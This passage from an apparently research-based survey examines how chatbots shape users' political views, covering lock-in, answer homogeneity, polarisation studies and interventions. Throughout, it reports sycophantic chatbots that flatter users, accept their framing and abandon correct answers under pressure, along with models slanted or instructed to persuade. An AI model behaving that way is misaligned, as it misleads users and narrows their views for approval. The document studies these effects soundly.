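Two of Rosen-Birch's other objections are weaker. He says nobody has shown that one language model's effect on another resembles its effect on a person. That is true, but by his own account the calculation uses only the simulated users' starting opinions, not any change in them. Their messages matter only because they affect the chatbot's replies. He also writes that the article ignores sycophancy, but Hvylya quotes Burn-Murdoch as reporting that hardliners on both sides still got moderating replies when the chatbots knew their leanings.

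The article's claim about social media has less support. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects that the article offers no evidence that social media is populist, and according to UnHerd, the article bases the claim on an earlier column by Burn-Murdoch himself. Even if radical voices are over-represented, that describes what people post, not how readers react.

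The two halves of the comparison also use different measures. Suppose half the posts in the tenant's feed score 5 and the other half 95. Their average is 50, so the formula that Burn-Murdoch applied to chatbots would move her from 90 to 82, which is further toward the middle than the chatbot moved her. It is implausible that a feed of extreme posts would have this effect, and if a simple average doesn't describe how a feed changes her views, it is unclear why it should describe how a chat does.

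On most political topics, popular chatbots give hardliners replies more moderate than their own views. It is still unknown whether reading those replies makes hardliners more moderate than an hour on X would.

### A survey that points the other way

Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Conversations with AI were "nearly three times less likely" than social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. The article infers from this that people become more certain the more they talk to AI. It also reports that 77% of respondents wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections.

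The survey can't show that AI makes people more certain, because people who are already certain may use it differently. The comparison also doesn't account for the different things people do with chatbots and social media. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has no belief to doubt, while several strangers may tell her she is wrong during an evening on social media. Doubt can also be harmful, yet it would count in social media's favour in this comparison even if a false post made a parent doubt that vaccines are safe.

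Still, the result is what one would expect from a tool that is trained to win users' approval and talks with them when no one else is present. It is also compatible with Burn-Murdoch's finding, since a person can become both more moderate and more certain.

### What a fair test would hold constant

Existing studies of direct answers, ranked feeds and search results differ in almost every aspect of their design. The 0.12 standard deviation increase from X's algorithm was measured after seven weeks, with a feed that may have been drawing on years of data about its users. Chatbot experiments typically measure people minutes after a short conversation with an assistant that has no information about them. A difference between the two results would therefore mostly reflect how the studies were designed.

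A fair test would begin with the same material, as Sharma and colleagues and Allu and Kagan did. For rent control, researchers could collect forty articles, twenty on each side. They would then randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. A chatbot that answers only from the forty articles.
2. A search engine that returns only those articles.
3. A feed that shows extracts from them as posts.
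4. The same amount of time spent reading about something else.

Everyone would get twenty minutes, and no tool would have any information about its user. Before, immediately after and a month later, participants would rate the policy and how certain they are, list the arguments they know on each side, and rate how warmly they feel toward tenants and landlords. Any difference between the first three groups would come from the format.

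After that, the researchers could change one feature at a time. They could add named sources to the chatbot's replies, or have it start the conversation with a list of the main positions. They could also give every tool the same facts about the user, or add comments from real people to the feed. If the chatbot with an opening list did as well as the feed at introducing unfamiliar arguments, the problem would be the empty text box that users start with rather than the composed reply.

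In this design, the feed and the chatbot draw on the same forty articles, but real ones don't. A feed's hostility comes largely from which posts it shows, and the shared pool removes that. So a second trial should use the real products with the material they normally show. For two months, one group might take all its housing questions to a chatbot, another might take them to a search engine, and a third might follow the subject only through social media. Participants would decide how much time to spend, because a source used for two hours a day can matter more than one used for two minutes, even if it has less effect per minute. The trial would show what happens when people switch sources, but not which feature was responsible.

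Researchers would also have to record what each group saw. Luettgau and colleagues, whose search group was meant to work without AI, note that many search engines now put an AI summary above the links. A group assigned to "search" today might therefore mostly read direct answers. Browser extensions like those in the X experiments could record this, at least on computers.

The effects may be so small that measuring them would be expensive. By the usual formula, a margin of error of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the change Stray and colleagues found, requires nearly 9,000 people per group. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers as successfully as Velez and colleagues did would reduce that to roughly 1,700.

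## Estimating the effect across all of an assistant's users

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is hard to detect in an experiment, but it could still matter when a billion people use the same few assistants. The effect on a society also depends on which way each person's views shift and how people then influence one another, so multiplying the individual effect by the number of users isn't enough to estimate it.

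### Why individual effects do not add up

Suppose an assistant moves every user's support for rent control by 2 points, up or down, on a 100-point scale. If it agrees with everyone, tenants' support rises by 2 points and landlords' falls by 2, so the gap between them grows by 4 points and the average stays the same. If its default answers favour rent control, everyone's support may rise by 2 points, so the average rises and the gap stays the same. If everyone moves toward a position in the middle, the gap shrinks by 4 points.

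An assistant that agrees with everyone can also leave both the tenant and her landlord taking fewer arguments seriously, without bringing their views any closer together. One that teaches everyone the same arguments can lead each user to consider more of them while making users' views more alike. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. AI-written answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for human answers, but were more similar to each other (0.535 versus 0.347 on a measure of similarity in meaning).

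Users also talk to one another, which can multiply a small slant. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a social network where an AI edits people's posts before others read them. Each person's view is a mix of their original opinion and the posts they read. If everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential, then

final shift in the average = first shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ) × s]

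where λ is the weight people keep on their original opinion, and s is how far the AI moves each post toward its own position, as a fraction of the distance. Say average support for rent control is 40, the AI's position is 60 and s is 0.1. The first round of editing shifts the average post by 2 points. With λ at 0.3, people's average view eventually rises by 3.8 points, and with λ at 0.1 it rises by 9.5. With λ at 0.5 it rises by only 1.8, so stubborn people dampen the slant. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the first one. But this AI edits posts again and again, and an assistant that someone consults twice a year about housing would have much less opportunity to do this.

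The same reply can also have different effects in different groups. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions with and without an assistant. A neutral assistant changed the average rating by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in like-minded groups and by 0.069 in mixed ones. They explain that like-minded people push one another toward extremes, which a neutral assistant interrupts, while people in mixed groups already hear other views. However, the like-minded groups were smaller and the measure ignores the direction of change, so chance alone would make the figure for those groups somewhat larger. Language models played all the participants, and Grisold and Schneider offer the result as a hypothesis to test.

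If users pass an assistant's influence on to non-users, comparing the two groups will underestimate it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found no significant link between people's use of AI help and changes in opinion diversity at the individual level, and describes this as consistent with an effect on the network as a whole. To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomise whole groups, such as towns or workplaces.

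### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that chatbots could trap a whole population in a false belief. By *lock-in* they mean that an idea becomes dominant and stays so, while the alternatives fade away. It would happen in a loop:

1. A company trains a model on what people write and prefer, so the model picks up their beliefs.
2. People consult the model, find that it supports a common belief, and become more confident in it.
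3. The company trains the next version on what these more confident people write.
4. The new version expresses the belief more firmly, and people take this as further confirmation.

Nobody has learned anything new about the world between the first step and the last. Users count their own beliefs twice because they don't realise the model got those beliefs from them. This feedback runs through training and reaches every user, whereas in the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated, it occurs within one person's conversation.

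In the formal model, one AI and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number, and each regularly gets a new measurement with some random error. The AI also receives every user's estimate and how sure they are, and every user receives the AI's. A *trust matrix* records how much weight each of them gives to each of the others' stated confidence. The AI gives each user a weight of λ₁, each user gives the AI a weight of λ₂, and users don't talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in occurs if

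(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose an AI has 100 users, each with ten studies' worth of evidence, and both weights are 0.2. The AI counts each user's evidence as two studies, for a total of 200, and each user counts the AI's 200 as 40. This is still reasonable, because the users have 1,000 studies' worth of evidence between them. But they then report those 40 back to the AI as if they were their own. Each round trip multiplies this borrowed confidence by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so the 40 become 160, then 640, then 2,560. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect on what users believe. If both weights are 0.05, each round trip multiplies borrowed confidence by 0.25, so it shrinks toward zero and everyone eventually finds the right answer.

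With 100 users, lock-in needs weights of only slightly more than 0.1. This low threshold depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If the AI averaged it instead, λ₁ would be 0.01, and lock-in would occur only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

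A belief in this model is also "false" if it is off by any amount. Since the users' measurements are unbiased, the early average of 100 of them will usually be close to the truth. The loop would do more damage if everyone's early evidence were wrong in the same direction. Developers can also improve an AI model with information that doesn't come from its users' opinions, which Qiu and colleagues list among the forces against lock-in.

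#### The simulation

To see whether the loop works with beliefs in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority they all consulted. The authority formed its view from the people's statements. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum, and one was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. On that topic, the average view started near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was at about 0.9. On all four topics, views ended up bunched near one end of the scale.

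The instructions explain some of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, required them to take an unambiguous stance in under ten words, and forbade them from calling the issue complex. These rules left almost no room for a middle position. The simulation also supplied no new evidence that might have corrected anyone.

The model's own opinions could also have produced the agreement. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Chuang and colleagues in which simulated people converged toward the biases of the model playing them. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), the same work found that the simulated people drifted toward accurate consensus, and that they split into camps only when researchers prompted them with confirmation bias. A simulation could test whether the feedback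 loop or the model's opinions caused the agreement by adding an authority that never sees the group's beliefs. If views converged just as much under that authority, the feedback loop would not be the cause.

### Diversity in real ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and general ones near the trunk. Their main measure of diversity is the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a random pair from users' messages. The smaller these branches are, the less diverse the messages. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

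Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend bent downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as should happen if the loop exists and newer versions have learned from more recent users. On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could test. A bend at a particular date is better evidence of the loop than a gradual decline, because most other influences change smoothly.

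There are several reasons not to conclude that ChatGPT narrowed people's beliefs:

- *The users may have changed.* If a new version attracted students with similar essay questions, diversity would fall without anyone changing their mind. To address this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six versions of their diversity measures fell after updates, but only two did so significantly, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).
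- *Users may have changed what they asked for.* A new version can be better at some tasks or refuse others, and people adapt. The bend would then have nothing to do with what the model had learned from earlier users.
- *The result depends on the measure.* At the last GPT-3.5 update, one alternative measure, the entropy of topics, bent upward rather than downward, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06).
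- *None of the measures records beliefs.* If the tenant praises rent control and her landlord attacks it, both messages contain the same concept and count as alike. Ten users who agree about everything but ask about ten different subjects count as diverse.

The last problem is the most serious because better statistics can't fix it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments. A company could rule out the first problem and solve the last by releasing a new version to a random half of its users and asking both halves about their views.

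### A slant that everyone shares

A population's views can also shift without any feedback loop if an assistant's ordinary answers lean one way. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote either with no political instructions or with a liberal or conservative slant. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

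| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

GPT-4o's default summaries made opinions 0.1 points (0.14 standard deviations) more liberal than Wikipedia's did. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the difference was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis moderately favoured no effect in each group. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia is closer to neutral. In an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the events' obscurity probably explains why there was an effect at all, and that it is unknown whether such effects accumulate over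 many uses. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a one-sided conversation had nearly vanished after nine weeks, so effects would accumulate only with frequent exposure.

A shared slant can shift people's views without making them more alike. The deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, so the gap between liberals and conservatives hardly changed. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives, which would widen the gap if anything. A slant reduces diversity only if the people furthest from the assistant's position move the most, as they did when Hackenburg and colleagues told chatbots to persuade.

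Using a different company's assistant may not avoid the slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The slants were largely similar across families, with models nudging posts in favour of gun control and against atheism, for example. A company can also introduce a slant with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok, when explaining posts about abortion on X, supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer significant once they removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives".

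### How alike models' answers are

If models from different companies give nearly the same answers, someone who asks a second chatbot gets a less independent opinion than they think. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one item from each of 96 categories, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of the answers for tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models' answers were more concentrated than lists produced by people in 18 of 20 categories, and they tended to leave out the answers people give second, such as orange and tomato.

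This test avoids a problem with earlier evidence. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", partly because embeddings of different models' answers were so similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that 20–32% of answers expressing different ideas also passed the similarity threshold because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs of answers still passed it two to three times as often, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, partly because it includes no human answers for comparison.

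Yang and colleagues did compare models with people, and found that each model added to a combination did less to widen its coverage of human answers. Even combined, the models covered less of the human range than a group of people the size of a single model's sample, and they missed unusual answers more than typical ones. Yang's tasks were creative, and Parikh's were trivial ones, such as naming a tree, that wouldn't change anyone's politics. These studies show that models can be much more alike than people, which makes a shared slant on political questions plausible, but they didn't measure one.

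### From similar writing to similar thinking

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that similar answers from language models will make people think alike. They say models tend to produce common phrasings and viewpoints, and users often accept a suggestion that is good enough instead of finding their own words. Because language carries people's perspectives and ways of reasoning, they argue, those narrow too. The resulting text then becomes part of the training data for later models. The argument appeared as an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026, according to Grimmett's article for the researchers' university, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. In that article, Sourati adds that people who don't use chatbots may feel pressure to sound like those who do.

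The evidence that conversational AI makes people's work more alike is strongest for writing. In one experiment, Indian participants who used AI to help them write about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. In another, ChatGPT helped people come up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. Neither result shows that people would still think or write differently a month later without the tool.

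The most direct evidence on opinions comes from a study by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about social media with a model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their own survey answers moved toward that side. This shows that co-writing can influence opinions, but not that it makes them more alike. If half the population wrote with a model that favoured social media and half with one that opposed it, opinions would spread out. Showing that assistants make opinions more alike therefore requires evidence that ordinary assistants lean the same way on the questions people ask, and that the effect on their users lasts. Sourati and colleagues themselves say that studies of long-term effects on thinking are lacking.

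### Telling learning from lost diversity

Convergence can also be beneficial. If everyone who thinks vaccines cause autism changed their mind, opinions would become less diverse and more accurate. Some of the convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* was clearly toward more accurate answers. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the correct answer.

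For factual questions, a simple identity separates the two cases:

average squared error = (group's average − truth)² + (standard deviation)²

Suppose five people guess what percentage of a city's flats have controlled rents, and the truth is 25. They guess 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so their average squared error is 225. Of that, 25 comes from the error in the group's average guess of 30, and the other 200 comes from their disagreement. If they all consult an assistant and settle on 27, the error falls to 4, so they have learned something. If they all settle on 40, the error is still 225, but everyone now makes the same mistake, so averaging their guesses no longer helps.

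A group's majority view can become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. So a society could benefit from accurate assistants and still need some people who reach their conclusions without them.

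Questions of value have no correct answer to compare people's views with, but researchers can test why those views converged. They could randomly assign people to assistants whose default answers differ. If each group drifts toward its own assistant's position, the assistant's slant is responsible. If all groups reach the same view, they may have responded to the same good arguments or to a slant that all the assistants share. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers should also compare that view with what people conclude after reading balanced material without AI.

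A second test is to give people strong new evidence against the view they converged on. People who learned from an assistant should be able to change their minds again, while those whose beliefs have locked in will barely move. Researchers can also ask the tenant to make her landlord's case, and ask him whether she got it right. If the two now agree on a modest rent cap and each can still make the other's case, they have lost much less than if neither remembers why anyone would object.

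## Changing the replies and checking whether users' views stay open

If an assistant leaves the tenant unable to make her landlord's case, its developer can change its instructions, its training, what it remembers about her or what it tells her about itself. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but often only by scoring the assistant's replies.

### Telling the assistant not to simply agree

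The easiest change is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. Naveed and Fain told their accuracy-first version of GPT-5.4-mini to judge users' claims on their merits, point out flaws in users' reasoning, stay respectful, and hold its position unless users offered new evidence or a good reason. The table compares this version with the same model without these instructions.

| | Ordinary | Accuracy first |
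|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing without question | 50% | 20% |
| Praised work more when the user said she liked it (50% = no effect) | 95% | 65% |
| Cleared both people in a conflict when each told the story | 25% | 19% |
| Correct after repeated pressure to change its answer | 60% | 82% |
| Correct on general knowledge questions | 54% | 53% |

The instructions barely hurt the model's performance on general knowledge and helped a lot under pressure. They helped least with personal conflicts, where in about one case in five the model still told both sides that they had done nothing wrong.

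The 200 people who discussed policies with these assistants moved further from the neutral point in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 28% with the ordinary one. The groups were small, so this difference is suggestive at best. Compared with the ordinary version, the accuracy-first version also moved ratings about 0.36 points toward disagreement with the statements discussed. All three statements called for a new rule or standard, such as a ban on single-use plastics. If most participants began in favour, an assistant that challenged whatever they said would have shifted the group's average toward disagreement, even if it favoured neither side.

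People liked this version less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. In a second study, 198 people wrote and revised emails. They added more words after this version's stricter feedback (15 on average, compared with 9), but their final emails were no better.

Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so people may have disliked how the assistant disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a prompt for both accuracy and warmth, and their results suggest that developers can avoid part of this dislike, but they tested the prompt on simulated users.

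### Training for coverage

An assistant can stop flattering the tenant and still never mention housing allowances. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, by Fu, Son and Bogunovic, addresses omission by rewarding a model for the number of different views it includes. The training works like this:

1. Start with a large collection of everyday moral situations, each with a list of perspectives that a model wrote and people reviewed. Remove near-duplicates and make sure that each situation has at least five distinct perspectives.
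2. Train a small program to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective.
3. Have the model write several answers to each question, and match the perspectives in each answer with those on the list. Each listed perspective can count only once.
4. Score every answer, and make the ones that beat their group's average more likely.

The score is

reward = a × coverage + b × uniqueness + a small bonus for correct format

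where a and b are weights that the researchers choose. Suppose the list for rent control has five perspectives and an answer gives four, two of which make the same point in different words. Its coverage is 0.6, and because only three of its four perspectives are distinct, its uniqueness is 0.75. Without the one-to-one matching, a model could earn more by rewording its favourite argument.

The researchers then used a separate program to check how well answers expressed the listed perspectives. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 17 points with an ordinary prompt, 27 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 47 after training. Asking for several perspectives raised the score about a third as much as training did. The trained model scored higher than an untrained one with nearly seven times as many parameters. It did worse on questions with more perspectives, averaging 55 when the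 list had five and 42 when it had ten.

These scores depend on the list, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that isn't on it. The matching program also uses embeddings, so it can mistake opposing claims for similar ones. The training rewards each answer separately, so over twenty turns the tenant might keep reading the same five perspectives. Higher coverage gives her the chance to learn her landlord's argument, but only a test with readers could show whether she does.

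### Choosing which opposing view to raise

An assistant can raise opposing views one at a time in a conversation, and it has to choose which to raise and how far each should be from the user's own view. A view close to the user's adds little, but the user may dismiss one that is very different.

Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, built a system that limits the distance between views and picks the view within that limit that adds the most new content. They compared two ways of measuring distance. One places each view on a five-point scale from against to for. The other records a stance (for, against or neutral) on each of five concepts, as *From Argumentation to Deliberation* does, so it can distinguish a landlord worried about housing supply from one worried about property rights.

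The researchers recruited 63 people through personal networks. Each person read five views on animal hunting and answered five questions about each view. Of the 15 possible combinations of concept and stance, people saw an average of 13.7 with the concept method and 11.0 with the single scale. More than half of the views picked using the single scale were at the participant's own position.

But the wider selection did not measurably improve understanding. When participants tried to reconstruct one of the views, they got 49% of its stances right with the concept method and 44% with the single scale. Guessing would give 33%, and the difference between the methods could easily be due to chance. Their written answers showed no deeper reasoning either. People made the most mistakes on concepts where they or the view's author had taken no position, rather than where the two disagreed. For example,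 the tenant might remember that her landlord disagrees about property rights, but wrongly assume he also has a view on tenants' security.

The experiment varied how the system measured distance but not how distant the views were, so the best distance for an assistant to choose is still unknown.

### Several voices instead of one

Ghosh and colleagues propose showing the user several personas with different perspectives side by side. They argue that this makes her compare conflicting replies, when a single polished one would leave her little to do. They base this on a review of research on chatbots and games rather than an experiment.

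The personas would typically run on the same underlying model, so they could leave out the same things. A "tenant" and a "landlord" might argue over rent caps for twenty turns without either mentioning housing allowances. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that models drift away from an assigned persona within about eight turns, so a long debate could end up being between two copies of the default assistant.

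Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a simpler prototype that gives a neutral answer to a political question and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. The menu tells the user which outlook each answer takes, but she can always pick the one she already holds. Showing two outlooks together prevents that, but it gives her more to read and somebody has to choose the two. A useful experiment would give one group a set of arguments in a single reply and another group the same arguments spread across personas, then ask both groups a week later what they remember.

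### Limiting what memory can influence

A developer could let memory supply the tenant's city and lease terms, but keep her opinions out of replies to political questions. The reason to do this is that in the audits by Jain and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, memory made several models more sycophantic and answers less varied.

Deleting stored opinions might not be enough, because a stored fact such as "volunteers for a tenants' union" also reveals an opinion. A stricter rule would let the assistant use a stored note only when the question requires it, but the assistant might then explain things the user already knows or give answers that don't fit the user's goal. Free Systems suggests that users who want the assistant to adopt a political outlook should declare it, instead of leaving the model to infer one.

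A developer could compare full memory, memory without opinions and no memory in a flipped-view audit, and then assign the same three settings to real users. The audit would show whether filtering out opinions works, but only the test with real users could show whether they keep a wider range of views.

### Warning users

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning before a conversation. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the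 middle.

Without a warning, people moved about 8 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (95% interval 37–59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect. Trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be chance.

The warning may have blocked more than half of the real persuasion. People who start near the end of a scale tend to answer a little closer to the middle the second time, which is also the direction the chatbot was pushing them. Some of the 8 points would then have occurred without any persuasion, and there is no reason to expect a warning about AI to reduce that part.

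Orchinik and Rand's chatbots never simply agreed with people, so their result doesn't show that a warning protects against agreement. A warning might still help, because agreeable replies also tend to emphasise one side. But the warning is meant to work by making people notice that someone is trying to change their mind, and the tenant won't notice that when the assistant tells her she is right. According to Fortune (2026), Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, said that sycophantic replies affect people even when they recognise them as sycophantic. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, warned users spiralled much less often, but these simulated users knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies. It would be easy to test Orchinik and Rand's warning with an agreeable assistant.

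Warnings can also make people resist corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation was less effective at correcting the misconception if participants had first read that the model was biased against their party. Neither experiment shows how to write a warning that makes people harder to mislead without also making them resist accurate information.

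### Conversations designed to reduce polarisation

Some researchers have built chatbots to bring opponents closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) told GPT-4o to persuade people toward the midpoint of a seven-point scale. In his first experiment, 811 Americans had six minutes to discuss US support for Ukraine. The midpoint meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded people who already held that view.

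The depolarising chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than a control chatbot did. It also narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives from 1.86 points to 1.58. The effect was still significant a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study. Participants said they understood their opponents better, but they felt no warmer toward them. They also enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less than the control group did.

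Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but its instructions were to validate people's opinions and leave them more confident. The 0.39-point difference is therefore between a chatbot that argued for the middle and a sycophantic one. The gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the control group, so the depolarising chatbot probably caused most of the difference.

His second experiment, on immigration, suggests that a conversation may not be necessary to move people toward the middle. About 280 people per group read a list of arguments, talked to the chatbot, or talked to a human who could earn a $1 bonus for moving them toward the middle. The chatbot and the human worked from the same list. People moved significantly toward the midpoint after the chatbot and after the text, and the differences between the three groups were not significant. People enjoyed the chatbot most.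 Since every group received some treatment, part of the movement could again be the usual drift toward the middle.

#### Who holds the opposing view

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot. They varied whether the chatbot played a supporter of the Democrats or the Republicans, and whether it agreed with the participant. The table compares three of the groups with participants whose chatbot supported their own party and agreed with them.

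| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarisation (out of 100) | Change in satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 |

The last reduction in polarisation disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. People's own positions did not change in any group. At least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them saw their party as further from their own view.

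An agreeing opponent lowered the polarisation score mainly by making people warmer toward the other party. A disagreeing ally lowered it mainly by making people colder toward their own party, which few would call an improvement in itself.

A chatbot playing an opponent who agrees with the user can also mislead. Suppose it plays a landlord who supports rent control, and a tenant concludes that landlords in general are closer to her view than she thought. If they aren't, she has become less hostile because of a false belief. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot mainly as a tool for studying how such conversations work, which is easier to defend than putting invented partisans in a product.

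#### Debate or discussion

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with collaborative discussion. Of the 527 American participants, 469 exchanged arguments with a chatbot that took the opposite side, either as a rival in a debate or as a partner in a discussion. Some participants defended their own view and others played devil's advocate. The remaining 58 wrote an essay alone.

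Discussion reduced affective polarisation more than debate did (by 0.26 standard deviations), but only among the devil's advocates. For people defending their own view, the style made no significant difference. This group became less polarised than the devil's advocates immediately afterwards, by about 0.2 standard deviations in both feelings and opinions. One likely reason is that they heard the chatbot argue for the other side, whereas the devil's advocates had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves while the chatbot defended what they already believed.

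At a second session two weeks later, the devil's advocates rated themselves as slightly better at taking other people's perspectives than they had at the first, but the researchers had not planned this analysis. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also showed less support for democratic norms afterwards than people who defended theirs in an essay, by 0.35 standard deviations. Measuring only polarisation would not have revealed this difference, but the essay groups were very small, so the result needs repeating.

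### Whether people would use such an assistant

An assistant that challenges people does not help those who switch to a more agreeable one. In studies by Naveed and Fain, Walter, and Kim and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings to the chatbots that challenged them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic assistant over two alternatives, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no demand for more sycophancy than an ordinary chatbot provides.

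People seem to mind balance much less than contradiction. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures an answer's neutrality by how much people on each side of an issue approve of it. Replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered approval by less than 10%. Approval from either side still rarely exceeded 70%, and models did worse when the question itself was politically charged. Free Systems describes similar results from its author's research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but both liked neutral answers best. But the people in these studies were judging answers, and they might feel differently about an assistant that mentioned landlords in every conversation for a month.

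The low ratings for the accuracy-first assistant also don't show that people want to be misled. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy under pressure in separate tests, so participants weren't weighing accuracy against a pleasant manner. Someone who knew that the ordinary version abandoned correct answers far more often might rate it differently.

An assistant can lose some approval by disagreeing with users more, but it might still be as popular as its predecessor if developers improve it in other ways. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want another conversation with GPT-5.2 than with the older GPT-4o, which they don't attribute to greater sycophancy.

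### Whether steering toward balance is legitimate

Making users consider other views is itself a form of influence. A tenant who wants help with a letter to the council hasn't asked for other views, and a company has a lot of power if it decides that she and millions of other people need them.

Aiming for no influence at all would be worse. CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* gives the hypothetical example of a model trained so that conversations with it never change how people intend to vote. This training would reward the model for arguing against any change of mind, hiding important information or even lying, because it would discourage changes of mind whether the reasons for them were good or bad.

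Kroner Dale and colleagues propose that an AI should influence people the way a deliberative poll does. Citizens who have heard both sides, rather than the company, would then determine which way the AI shifts people's views. But a manipulative chatbot could produce the same average shifts as a good discussion, so comparing those shifts can't show how an assistant changed anyone's mind. The comparison also does little to distinguish today's products, since Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between six models in how they changed people's views.

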